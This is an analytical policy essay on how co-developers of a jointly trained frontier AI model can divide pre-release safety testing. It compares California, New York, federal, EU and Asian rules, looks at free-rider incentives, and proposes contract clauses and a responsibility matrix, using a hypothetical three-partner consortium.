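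A developer must publish the transparency report when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Making the model available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment. Without that exclusion, a developer would have to publish the report before sending the model to an outside laboratory for the tests the report is supposed to summarise.

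In the example the early handovers are safe for a simpler reason. North's checkpoint contains 6×10^25 operations and South's 9×10^25, so neither is a frontier model yet. The exclusion becomes important at the end, when West sends the finished weights back to the other two. If they want them for final tests, West is not deploying the model. If South wants to sell access to it, South is a third party receiving a frontier model for use, and the handover looks like a deployment by West. (If the three together are one developer, South isn't a third party, and deployment happens only when someone outside the group gets access.)

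This may leave a gap when combined with the definition of a frontier developer. Suppose only North qualifies. West sends the finished weights to South for evaluation in September, and South releases them to the public in October. South owes no report because it isn't a frontier developer, even though it has deployed a frontier model. North is a frontier developer but hasn't made anything available to anyone. North might count as deploying the model through South if their agreement authorises the release, but the text doesn't make that clear.

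SB 53's staff protections have the same gap because they bind only frontier developers. Those developers may not prevent employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a serious danger to the authorities, or punish them for doing so. If South isn't a frontier developer, a safety engineer there who knows about the virus data has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

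### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments replaced the original text with a version modelled on SB 53, including that law's two-step definition of a frontier developer and its revenue test.

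But New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amendments, does define "person". The definition matches the one in California's vetoed bill, including the phrase "group of persons acting in concert", and largely closes the gap that California left open. North, South and West fit that description and have together used 1.1×10^26 operations, so the group is a frontier developer.

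| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" | Not defined | Includes joint ventures and groups acting in concert |
| Universities | No exemption | Exemption for academic research at accredited universities in the state |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement |
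| Civil penalty for large developers | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

The definition leaves two questions open. It covers "nongovernmental" organisations, so if South were a government laboratory, its computing power might not count. North and West together would then have used only 8×10^25 operations, and the gap would return. It is also unclear how the revenue test applies to a group. If the group is the same as its members, their revenues should count, and North, South and West easily qualify as large. If only income from the joint project counts, the group may have earned nothing yet.

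New York can settle such points more easily than California, because its Act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets that office adopt rules "as needed". The Act also requires each large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement naming a contact person and two substitutes. This would give the authorities someone to contact in a group of companies, but the contact's only stated task is to receive inquiries, and the Act doesn't divide the work among the members. The Act leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, as North presumably would if the harm came from South's dataset.

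In the bill as first introduced in 2025, New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, accredited colleges and universities didn't count as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. The amended Act exempts them from the whole law for such research, but now mentions only those "in New York state". It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. SB 53 has no comparable exemption, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

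This exemption causes a problem for a mixed consortium because it applies to the university and not to the model. If West were a New York university, it would have no duties under the law for its academic research. That would leave North and South, which used 9×10^25 operations between them. It is unclear whether West's share would still count toward the group's total. It probably would, because the exemption removes the university's duties but the training still took place. If so, North and South would have to report on a model whose last and most accessible version came from an exempt partner.

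The amended Act drops the 2025 bill's rule on transferred intellectual property. Under that rule, a developer that transferred all its rights in a model, including the right to resell it, passed its duties to the recipient. This would have suited commissioned development, where the client takes over everything. Under the amended Act, the company that trained the model remains its frontier developer after the sale. The client also counts as one only if it initiated the training and can be said to have used the computing power. The only part of the old rule that remains is the requirement that a large developer renew its disclosure statement when ownership of the model changes. North, South and West could not have used the old rule, because each of them keeps the weights.

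The amendments also removed the provision closest to a safety standard. The version that reached the governor would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison. Like California, New York now relies on publication and on developers following their own frameworks.

### Federal access before release

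President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their abilities in cyber operations rather than on computing power. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

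The classification depends on what the model can do, so dividing the training among three partners doesn't change it. It is unclear which partner should give the government access, because the order uses the word "developers" without defining it and doesn't mention jointly made models. In practice, any partner with the finished weights could provide access, and the order would not stop West from doing so without consulting North. It is also unclear whether sending a nearly finished model to a co-developer counts as a release to a "trusted partner". If it does, the period for government access might have to come before West hands the model to North and South, rather than before the public launch.

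The framework might answer these questions, but the administration finalised it in August and kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article from October, lists among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments. A consortium with members in several countries would need to know whether such sharing is allowed before promising a model to, say, a British government testing institute. Large companies have read the framework, but open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A university consortium that plans to publish its weights is therefore among the least likely to know the rules.

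Developers cannot safely assume that "voluntary" means optional. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical account also by Conner, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Both cases involved a single company that could withdraw or hold back its own model. With three holders of the weights, the government would need all three to comply.

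Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a Senate draft would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. If the bill passed in that form, New York's definition of "person" could lose its effect soon after coming into force, and the federal definition of a developer would determine who is responsible for a shared model.

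### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies its safety duties to AI systems whose cumulative training computation reaches a set threshold. Splitting the training among partners therefore shouldn't lower the total, although it can in California. "AI business operators" must assess and reduce the risks. The term covers both those who develop and provide AI and those who build services on it, so more than one partner could be responsible.

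The Chinese rules most likely to affect a joint project with foreign partners are those on exports. China's export-control catalogue has covered some AI technologies, including recommendation algorithms, since 2020. If South were a Chinese company and such controls applied to its checkpoint but not to use of the model through a programming interface, South might need permission to send the checkpoint to West. Without the checkpoint, West could still run ordinary capability tests through the interface, but not tests that need the weights, and so might underestimate what the model can do.

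## Choosing how to divide the testing

A law may identify who is responsible for testing a shared model, but it rarely settles who should do the work, so the partners have to divide it themselves. Under the EU rules, North could be the provider and still have West's staff run every test. In California, possibly none of the three partners has any legal duty, but the model still needs testing.

The developers can appoint a lead tester, who is responsible for making sure all agreed tests are done, and have the lead run every test. Alternatively, each developer can test what it contributed, or every developer can test the whole model. They can also form a joint team or bring in an outside evaluator.

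### What makes a suitable tester

Good testing requires knowledge of what went into the model, access to the weights, testing skill and control. These are divided among North, South and West. The tester should also be independent, with nothing to gain from a good result.

Control is the power to act on a bad result by changing the model or holding back its release. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI used for offensive hacking, argues that a party's responsibility depends on the control it actually has. A model's provider should therefore not be the only party with a duty to assess a system that someone else built around the model.

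Independence is the hardest quality to find inside a project. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that under current safety frameworks the developer picks the risk categories, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Co-developers can reduce this problem a little by judging one another's work. North has no professional pride at stake in the refusals West trained, but both companies want the release to go ahead.

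| | North | South | West | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Its own pre-training | The private dataset | Post-training | Only what the partners disclose |
| Access to the finished weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, before the others | If the partners grant it |
| Testing skill | Limited | Limited | Experienced red-teamers | High, if well chosen |
| Control | Directs the project | Holds a copy of the weights | Holds a copy and can retrain the model | None |
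| Independence | Wants the release | Has its own data at stake | Would judge its own safeguards | Greatest, unless it depends on the partners for work |

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule for weighing such differences. The profile is voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, and builds on a general risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute. Under the rule, a developer should take on a task if it has enough information or capability to act constructively, if it has the opportunity to develop that capability, or if its information or capability is "substantially greater than others in the value chain". This is among the profile's minimum expectations for anyone who uses it.

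By this rule, checking the private dataset is clearly South's job. A biology evaluation of the finished model is harder to assign. West has the red-teamers, South knows the data, and North could hire testers, so all three are arguably responsible. Under the rule, North can't avoid the task by never employing anyone able to do it. But the rule doesn't determine which of the three should do it, so they could still wait for one another.

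Barrett and colleagues mainly discuss a chain in which one developer releases a base model and others adapt it, but some of their advice also suits co-developers. They say a developer that substantially extends a model by fine-tuning should consider following the guidance for base developers, including on testing. If West followed this advice, it would have to look for dangerous abilities as well as test the model's refusals.

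They also adopt NIST's recommendation that an organisation manage development and testing separately, so that testers can independently correct problems in development. A sensible compromise for South's private dataset is for South to describe the riskiest parts and help write the questions, while another partner's staff run the evaluation and score the answers.

### Comparing the five arrangements

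Some invented figures make the costs easier to compare. Suppose the finished model has a 4% chance of causing an accident that would cost the partners €300 million in total. Their expected loss is €12 million. A full test costs €4 million and has a three-in-four chance of finding the problem in time, so it prevents €9 million of the expected loss.

Having one lead tester do everything is the cheapest way to test the finished model fully, because the partners pay the €4 million only once. One team uses one protocol, so the scores are comparable, and it has a complete list of what it has and hasn't tested. It can also catch dangers that arise from combining the partners' work. But it may miss problems because of its own blind spots or because the others fail to mention something. If West is the lead tester and nobody tells it about the virus data, it may run only a standard biology benchmark.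 The other partners may also stop worrying about safety once someone else has the job. The arrangement suits a project in which one partner has much better testers than the rest and the others will answer its questions.

If each partner tests only its own contribution, nobody has to reveal private data, and the people who know the material run each test. They can find errors early, such as benchmark questions that have slipped into a dataset. The total cost may well be under €4 million. But no one tests the finished model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* gives an example of what testing the parts separately can miss. A small model with 1.2 billion parameters found none of nine software bugs by itself, but a pipeline built around the same model found all nine. The pipeline added coordinating software, a set of starting inputs and a layer that matched code patterns to known types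 of weakness.

That experiment added software to a model, whereas South and West change the weights, so we can't use it to estimate how often joint training produces such a surprise. It does show that a reassuring result for one component can be worthless as evidence about the whole system. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators look at foundation models or finished applications and miss other components and the interactions between them. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that builds someone else's component into a digital product remains responsible for the security of the assembled product and can't pass all of that responsibility back to the supplier.

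Partners might try to fill the gap by sending one another their test reports. Writing about AI agents under EU law, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that similar duties, based on what providers disclose, don't adequately deal with fragmented responsibility. Testing by contribution works well as a supplement, but it is enough by itself only when the contributions stay separate, for example if one partner supplies an input filter that the others can remove.

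Having every partner test the whole model costs €12 million in the example, and each additional test prevents less loss than the one before. The first prevents €9 million of the expected loss, leaving €3 million. A second, if fully independent, prevents three quarters of the remainder, or €2.25 million, and a third prevents about €0.56 million. Together the three tests prevent €11.8 million, slightly less than they cost. If the accident would cost ten times as much, however, the second test would prevent €22.5 million and the third €5.6 million, so all three would be worth paying for.

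Those figures hold only if the teams make unrelated mistakes. If all three use the same benchmark with the same prompts, they may all miss the same problems, and the second and third tests add almost nothing. Partners who pay for repeated tests should vary the methods, perhaps with one team using automated attacks and another using human experts. This arrangement is best for the most serious risks. It also suits rivals who don't trust one another's results, and developers who release a model under both their names and may each be fully responsible under EU law.

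A joint team puts staff from all the partners under one leader. South's virologists can suggest what to probe for and West's red-teamers can run the tests, so this team has the best chance of finding a danger that no partner would have found alone. It costs more than a single lead tester because people have to agree on methods, work in a secure place and wait for one another's lawyers. The partners can also write their own test questions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* includes jointly developed benchmarks and datasets among its proposed evaluation methods. West's trainers shouldn't see those questions before training ends, or they may train the model on them, even unintentionally.

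Members of a joint team still work for companies that want to release the model. Barrett and colleagues describe the three lines of defence, a structure for a single company in which researchers, risk managers and internal auditors form separate lines and the last two report to the board or its committees. A consortium could adapt this by having the joint team report to the partners' senior management rather than to the head of training. A joint team is most worthwhile in a long project, where the partners can set it up once and use it to test several models.

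An outside evaluator has the least reason to hope for a favorable result. It may bring expertise that the partners lack, such as experience with classified or hazardous biological information. But the partners have to pay its fee, prepare secure access and spend staff time explaining the model. An evaluator with only two weeks and an ordinary user's access may miss an ability that an insider with access to the model's weights would have found.

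Hiring an evaluator also answers only part of the objection in *The Conscience Fallacy*. If North chooses the risks and sets the pass mark, the evaluator can measure the model independently, but North still decides which risks the public should bear. Letting the evaluator add its own tests would help. Having all three partners select and pay the evaluator would also help, because it then wouldn't depend on the goodwill of the partner whose work looks worst. Outside evaluation suits severe risks and small consortia without their own testers, provided the partners leave enough time for it.

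For North, South and West, a mixture looks best. North could be the lead tester, since it directs the project and is probably the provider under EU law. It would rely on West's red-teamers to run the general tests and on South to check the private dataset. An outside team could run the biology evaluation, where South's data is most likely to cause surprises and an error would do the most harm. North would remain responsible for the whole list, including any test that another party forgot.

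### Why nobody may pay for a worthwhile test

A full test costs €4 million and prevents an expected loss of €9 million, so the three partners gain €5 million in total. But if they would share the loss equally and have no agreement on who tests, they face a free-rider problem. The test saves each partner only €3 million, so a partner who pays for it alone is €1 million worse off than if nobody had tested, while the other two gain €3 million each without paying anything.

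| Who pays | North's net gain (€ million) | South's net gain (€ million) | West's net gain (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| North alone | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| North and South, equally | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All three, equally | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

North and South could go ahead without West and still gain €1 million each. But West would gain more than either of them, so each partner has a reason to hold out and hope the other two pay.

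The problem depends on how many partners there are and how they share the loss. With two equal partners, each would save €4.5 million, so either would gain by paying for the test alone. With nine, each would save only €1 million. Three partners can also avoid the problem if one of them bears more than €4 million of the loss. A practical advantage of making a single party legally responsible is that it can raise that party's loss above this amount. If North, as the EU provider, expected to lose a further €2 million in fines by skipping the test, it would save €5 million by spending €4 million on it.

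Even partners who cooperate perfectly would skip some useful tests, because they count only their own losses. Suppose a test costs €10 million and prevents €9 million in losses to the partners and €50 million in harm to the public. The test is worth running for society as a whole, but the partners would save €1 million by skipping it.

#### When partners work in turn

North, South and West work one after another, which gives the earlier partners another temptation. They can leave safety problems for whoever comes last. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a formal model. A general-purpose developer, *G*, brings a technology to safety level β₀. A specialist, *D*, then adapts it and brings it to level β₁. They share revenue that rises with the final level of safety. In the simplest numerical version, *G* receives a fraction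 δ of the revenue and the payoffs are:

*U*<sub>G</sub> = δβ₁ − β₀²

*U*<sub>D</sub> = (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster the more of it a developer does. Suppose the two developers share the revenue equally, so δ = 0.5. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to the safety level, which ends at 0.5, and each earns 0.1875.

A regulator then requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. The general developer can now skip safety work entirely, because the specialist must make up the difference to sell anything. The general developer's payoff rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls to about 0.005, barely enough to keep it from giving up. Final safety drops only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49, but the specialist now does all the safety work. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both developers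 receive some revenue, some weak requirement on the specialist backfires in this way. They also find that the effect is larger when the general developer keeps more of the revenue.

Setting requirements for both developers can produce much better results. If the general developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, the final safety level doubles to 1 and each developer earns 0.25, more than either earned without regulation.

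The two developers couldn't rely on an informal promise to reach this outcome. Once the general developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn most by stopping at 0.75. That would give the specialist 0.3125 and leave the general developer with 0.125, less than it earned with no deal. The general developer can foresee this, so it wouldn't do the extra work. Laufer and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each does better by defecting, and see regulation as a commitment device that both developers would be willing to pay for.

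In 49,686 simulated games, the developers chose performance as well as safety. Regulation backfired when it was weak and fell mostly on the specialist. Both developers gained when the requirements fell about equally on them.

The model only partly resembles a shared training project. It covers safety work in general, and its specialist adapts a technology for a particular market. It also assumes that safer products earn more and that a regulator can measure safety exactly, which no pre-release test can do. But co-developers do face the temptation it describes. If their agreement requires only West to test the finished model, North and South have less reason to fix problems before handing over their checkpoints. Requiring each of them to run tests before its handover would make it harder to leave everything to West. A binding contract could provide the commitment that regulation provides in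 the model.

### What other laws offer as templates

EU law on clinical trials, chemicals and personal data already offers three ways for companies and universities to share safety duties, but each only partly fits shared AI models.

#### Clinical trials

A clinical trial must have one or more sponsors, who take responsibility for starting and managing the trial and arranging its finance. Under Article 72 of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, each sponsor has all of a sponsor's responsibilities unless the sponsors divide them in a written contract. Any duty the contract doesn't assign falls on all of them. According to the European Commission's guidance on the Regulation, a national authority may then expect any of the sponsors to carry out that duty.

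This rule would cover the forgotten biology evaluation. If North, South and West had left it out of their contract, each would be responsible for it, and none could use the omission as a defense. The free-rider problem would remain, since each might still hope that another would pay for it, but an authority could end the delay by choosing one of them to run it.

Sponsors cannot share every duty. They must name one sponsor to handle the authorisation procedure, one to answer questions from participants, investigators and authorities, and one to carry out any corrective measures that an authority orders, though the same sponsor may take more than one role. According to the Commission, the sponsor in charge of authorisation needs full access to the documentation. A similar rule for AI would give North a strong claim to see records about South's dataset. A sponsor may also delegate its tasks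 in writing to another organisation, but it stays responsible for them. A lead tester that hires an evaluator should likewise stay responsible for the work it delegates.

The EU adopted this arrangement after a stricter one caused trouble. The earlier law, the Clinical Trials Directive, was widely understood to require a single sponsor. A 2006 assessment, *The Clinical Trials Directive: How Is It Affecting Europe's Noncommercial Research?*, lists this among the main obstacles that academic researchers reported. Investigators, hospitals and the hospitals' owners had to sign chains of agreements to settle who was liable. European LeukemiaNet (2009), reporting on a workshop five years after the directive's introduction, found that people still disagreed about what "single" and "sponsor" meant. Many participants assumed that a trial could have only one sponsor, but British law explicitly allowed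 sponsors to share responsibilities, and the French authority had approved at least one trial with two.

Both accounts predate Article 72, so they show the drawbacks of insisting on one responsible party but not how well the new default works. The Commission proposed changes to the Regulation in December 2025, but a working document from the Council of the European Union leaves Article 72 unchanged, which suggests the Commission saw no urgent problem with it.

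Organizations that are legally allowed to share duties may still be unable to perform them. *Identifying obstacles hindering the conduct of academic-sponsored trials for drug repurposing* examined six academic trials for rare diseases, and three had difficulties with the sponsor's role. One lacked legal support from its institutions, another could not arrange co-sponsorship, and the third had too little experience with quality assurance. A university in an AI consortium could easily lack the same legal support or quality assurance experience.

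British guidance puts more emphasis on ability. The Clinical Trials Toolkit describes co-sponsors, who divide duties and liabilities according to their expertise and capacity in relation to the study's risk, and joint sponsors, who accept joint liability for everything. Partners in an AI project could choose either form, or combine them by dividing the tests they have thought of and accepting joint responsibility for the rest.

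The comparison with clinical trials fails in two important respects. First, a trial needs authorisation before it starts, so an outside authority can notice that a sponsor has forgotten something, whereas the EU's rules for general-purpose models do not require anyone to authorise a foundation model before release. Second, an authority can suspend a trial and stop doctors from giving the drug to more participants, but if South has published the shared model's weights, no order to South can bring back the copies.

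#### Chemicals

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, has the closest equivalent to a lead tester. Companies that make or import the same substance register it jointly. One of them, with the others' agreement, acts as lead registrant and submits the shared data on the substance's hazards, while each company reports its own identity and quantities. The companies must share the results of tests on vertebrate animals instead of repeating them, and must make every effort to divide the costs fairly.

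This is a good remedy for free-riding, because a company that wants to sell the substance can't just wait for the others to pay. An equal split of the €4 million test would cost each partner about €1.33 million. A company may also submit some data separately in certain cases, for instance if it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of studies. Co-developers might want the same right, so that West could submit its own result if it thought North's test was too easy.

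The European Chemicals Agency has repeatedly found required safety information missing from registrations. This doesn't prove that lead registrants do worse work than companies acting alone, but an omission in a shared file affects every company that relies on it. Co-developers should therefore read the lead tester's results and check for missing tests, even if they don't repeat any of the tests that were done.

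A chemical is the same whichever company makes it, apart from impurities, so one toxicity study can serve them all for years. A foundation model changes with every round of training, so a test of the joint release won't cover a version South later trains for itself. REACH also lists the information companies must provide, and requires more at higher tonnages. AI law has no comparable list of tests, so a lead tester has to decide what to test as well as how to pay for it.

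#### Personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes organisations joint controllers if they jointly decide why and how to process personal data. Under Article 26, they must agree on who meets which obligations, especially those towards the people whose data they use. Those people can exercise their rights against any of the controllers, whatever the controllers have agreed.

*Digital Biomarkers in Psychiatric Research* recounts an example from the European Data Protection Board, the body that coordinates the EU's data protection authorities. A trial's sponsor and an investigator are joint controllers if they draft the research protocol together, but if the investigator merely accepts a protocol the sponsor wrote, the sponsor is the controller and the investigator is a processor, who handles data on the controller's behalf. A similar test could distinguish co-developers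 from contractors. South would share responsibility for testing if it helped decide what the model was for and how to train it, but not if it only ran a training job to North's specification.

A written division of duties can be practical. The European Medicines Agency has published a 14-page one for the EU's clinical trials database, under a parallel rule for EU institutions. Its *Joint Controllership Arrangement* cites the requirement that joint controllers determine their responsibilities "in a transparent manner". Co-developers could likewise publish who will run each test, so that outsiders could spot a missing test before the release.

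The main difficulty has been deciding who counts as a joint controller. *Joint controllers in large research consortia* describes a webinar in April 2021 at which Evert-Ben van Veen summarised the case law and the Board's draft guidelines. Applied literally, these would make every partner in a research consortium a joint controller. Van Veen thought this extreme and proposed criteria for deciding which partners to include. An AI consortium with 40 members would face the same question. Making all of them responsible for testing would burden a member that only supplied a few translated texts, and might lead others to assume that someone else was doing it.

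Data protection also has a safeguard that AI testing lacks. A person who asks for a copy of their data and gets no reply knows that someone has neglected a duty, and can complain to an authority. Nobody outside the project is waiting for the result of a biology evaluation, so if North, South and West all forget to run it, they may not find out until someone misuses the model.

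## Writing the testing duties into the agreement

If North, South and West divide the tests at a meeting and West later skips one, North can do little about it unless West promised the test in a contract. Partners who train a model together normally sign a joint development agreement, which settles what each contributes and who owns the result. They can put the testing duties in the same document.

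Companies announce joint models but seldom publish the contracts, so outsiders usually can't see whether anyone promised to test the model. The most useful public texts come from Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. These texts have to suit any kind of research, so partners in an AI project must add the testing terms themselves.

One of these texts is the European Commission's model grant agreement, which the partners sign with the funder. The June 2026 version makes them "jointly responsible for the technical implementation" of the project. If one partner doesn't do its part, the others must find someone who will, without any increase in the grant. For example, if the annex describing the work assigns West a virology evaluation and West never runs it, North and South must get it done. The rule doesn't help if nobody put the evaluation in the annex.

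The partners also need a contract among themselves. According to BayFOR's *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026), the de facto standard is DESCA, a template that European research organisations maintain. The March 2026 update to DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024) made changes concerning associated partners, claims against auxiliary persons and Belgian law.

For the tests, co-developers can borrow from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put the text in the public domain. It wrote the framework for a single developer, so co-developers have to replace each "we" with the name of an organisation.

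### The clauses

#### What counts as release

If the agreement treats only the public launch as release, West could use the model on customers' insurance claims for months, or run a trial in 50 hospitals, before any duty to test begins. The partners could instead count any access by outsiders as release, which would cover the trial but not West's internal use. Counting every use beyond training and testing would cover both, but an engineer who wants to try the model as a coding assistant would have to wait for the full set of tests.

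A better solution is to require more tests at each successive stage. METR proposes light, possibly automated evaluations before a developer gives new teams access, gives the model new tools or uses it for significant internal operations. The full assessment comes before the model goes on the market. Co-developers could add separate stages for limited trials and for publishing the weights, since they can end a trial but can't recall published weights.

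The developers should also set conditions for the testing itself, because a model can do harm during evaluation. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) report in *Law at the Speed of AI* that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

#### The test plan and pass marks

A promise of "reasonable testing" is nearly impossible to enforce, because each partner can claim its testing was reasonable. A fixed list of tests is enforceable but goes out of date, perhaps before a long project ends. The partners can avoid both problems by naming the risks to test for in the contract itself and listing the tests in an annex, which they can change by a set procedure. That procedure should make it harder to remove a test than to add one.

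The developers should agree on the pass marks before anyone sees a result. Otherwise a partner with a launch date to meet will be tempted to accept a bad score. In METR's example for cyberattacks, a model enters a higher risk tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer must then add safeguards, such as checking the identity of users who want the advanced cyber abilities, but isn't necessarily barred from releasing the model.

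North and South could still disagree about how to apply a mark like this. Suppose the model solves 92 of 200 such challenges, or 46%. With only 200 challenges, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 53%. North might call this a pass and South a fail, so they need to decide beforehand whether the mark applies to the score or to the upper end of the range. They also need to agree on the number of attempts, the tools, and whether the testers first remove the model's refusals.

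#### The lead tester

The partners can name one organisation as lead tester, rotate the role or give it to a committee. Rotation spreads the burden, but a test can be missed between terms. A committee lets everyone take part, but each member can easily assume that another is handling a problem. It is safer to name one organisation, with a particular person and a deputy. The lead tester should be responsible for any test that the agreement doesn't assign.

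The lead tester also needs the power to obtain information and demand repeat tests. In DESCA's structure for smaller projects, the leaders of the work packages (the parts of a project) form a group that assesses progress but has no formal decision-making power. Each partner must promptly give a work package leader the information it reasonably needs, so making testing a work package gives its leader a right to ask questions. The partners would have to add a right to demand a repeat test. Under DESCA, a partner that hires a subcontractor remains responsible for the work, so North couldn't blame an evaluator it hired for a test that never took place.

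#### Who pays

The partners can split the €4 million test cost equally or by training compute. If they split it by compute, North pays €2.18 million, South €1.09 million and West €0.73 million. Under either rule, each partner pays less than the €3 million that the test saves it in expected losses, so both rules overcome the free-rider problem, provided that the partners sign before anyone can hold out.

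It is harder to decide who pays for extra tests. If South's data makes a second biology evaluation necessary, it seems fair for South to pay, but South would then have a financial reason to keep quiet about the data. A shared reserve for repeat tests avoids that. The partners should set the money aside at the start, because testing comes last and overspending on training would otherwise reduce what is left for it.

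#### Access to weights and data records

The lead tester could receive a copy of the weights, work on the machines of the partner that holds them, or use the model only through an interface. A copy allows the most thorough tests but gives someone another place to steal the weights from. Interface access carries the least risk of theft, but the tester can't retrain the model to remove its refusals.

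South could open the whole dataset, open it only to an outside evaluator, or supply a record of its sources, topics and filters. DESCA grants access rights for project work if the recipient's assigned tasks would otherwise be impossible, significantly delayed or much more expensive. The partners should explicitly assign the dataset check to someone, because the claim to access depends on having the task.

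Under DESCA's warranty clause, a partner that supplies information or materials gives no warranty that they are sufficient or fit for their purpose, and the recipient alone is liable for how it uses them. A separate clause requires reasonable measures to ensure accuracy, but South could still argue that what its two-page summary said was accurate, even though it left out the virus data. North should ask for an express statement, such as that the dataset contains no laboratory protocols for pathogens except those on an attached list. DESCA's commentary allows partners to accept extra liability of this kind if they define it clearly.

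#### Reporting bad results

Under DESCA, partners must promptly report any significant problem "likely to affect the Project". South could decide that one poor biology score wasn't significant, or that it should rerun the test a few times first. The agreement can prevent this by requiring partners to report every result, including those from abandoned runs, or only results beyond a fixed mark. Reporting everything creates more paperwork but doesn't depend on the judgement of the partner whose work looks bad. The agreement could give partners 24 hours to tell the lead tester about a result beyond the mark, and let them report the rest in a monthly file. The urgent deadline has to be shorter than any legal deadline that North faces, such as New York's 72 hours for a critical safety incident.

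Breaking the reporting rule also needs to have a quick consequence. DESCA gives a partner in breach 30 calendar days after formal notice to fix it. If the launch is two weeks away, the model would be public before that period ended. Two or three days is more sensible for safety duties, with the partner's access to new checkpoints suspended in the meantime. The partners must also settle who can stop a release, which needs its own decision procedure.

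#### Hazardous findings

Testers may find a set of prompts that makes the model explain how to modify a virus. Sharing the prompts with every partner raises the chance of a leak, but partners who don't have them can't judge how serious the problem is or fix it. The partners can tell everyone in the group that the problem exists and how severe it is, but give the prompts only to named people who need them to fix it.

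The European Commission's model agreement has a similar rule for information that a party marks in writing as sensitive. Partners may share it only with staff and participants who need it for the project and have a duty to keep it confidential. Unless the parties agree otherwise, they may use it only to carry out the grant agreement. If West learned that a training method had taught the shared model something dangerous, the same rule could stop West from checking its own models for that fault. Co-developers should let each other use sensitive information for safety work outside the shared project.

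DESCA's liability terms also give partners a reason to keep quiet about safety problems. Partners aren't liable to one another for lost profits or other indirect losses unless they breach confidentiality. An engineer at South who warns too many people could therefore cost the company more than one who reports nothing. The confidentiality clause needs an exception for reports to the lead tester, the other partners' safety staff and the authorities.

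#### When a partner leaves

If South leaves mid-project, the only people who know the private dataset leave with it. DESCA requires a departing partner to provide all necessary input, deliverables and documents for the period it took part in. In projects with lump-sum funding, it must also write a report on its work, and the commentary recommends that it advise the others on taking over its tasks. For a model, the handover should include the data records, the raw test results and a contact who will answer questions until the release.

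South may also leave with a half-trained checkpoint. The partners could require it to delete the weights, although deletion would be hard to verify. Or they could let South keep the weights but forbid release until the checkpoint passes the agreed tests. Without either rule, South could publish an untested version a week after leaving.

#### Duties that outlast the project

A consortium agreement ends when the partners have met their obligations, so a promise to help with testing may end on the project's last day while the model stays in use for years. DESCA keeps certain provisions in force afterwards, including those on access rights, confidentiality and liability, but testing isn't among them. The partners should add the duties to test before any later release, report newly discovered dangers and keep records. The EU's product liability rules are a guide to how long to keep the records,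 since an injured person generally has ten years from the product's arrival on the market to bring a claim, and 25 if the injury was slow to appear.

### A responsibility matrix

North, South and West can put the main duties in a table and attach it to the contract. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the four roles in the code's Commitment 8. Partners can also apply these roles across several companies. In the table, the partner responsible for a test has the ownership role, and the partner that checks it has the assurance role.

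| Test | Who does it | Who checks it | Who answers for it | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the private dataset for hazardous material and benchmark questions, before training | South | Outside evaluator, on a sample | South | North and West, as a summary |
| Dangerous-capability tests of North's checkpoint, before handover | North | West | North | South and West |
| Dangerous-capability tests of South's checkpoint, before handover | South | West | South | North and West |
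| Finished model: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Outside evaluator, with advice from South's virologists | North | North | All partners get the scores; named staff get the details |
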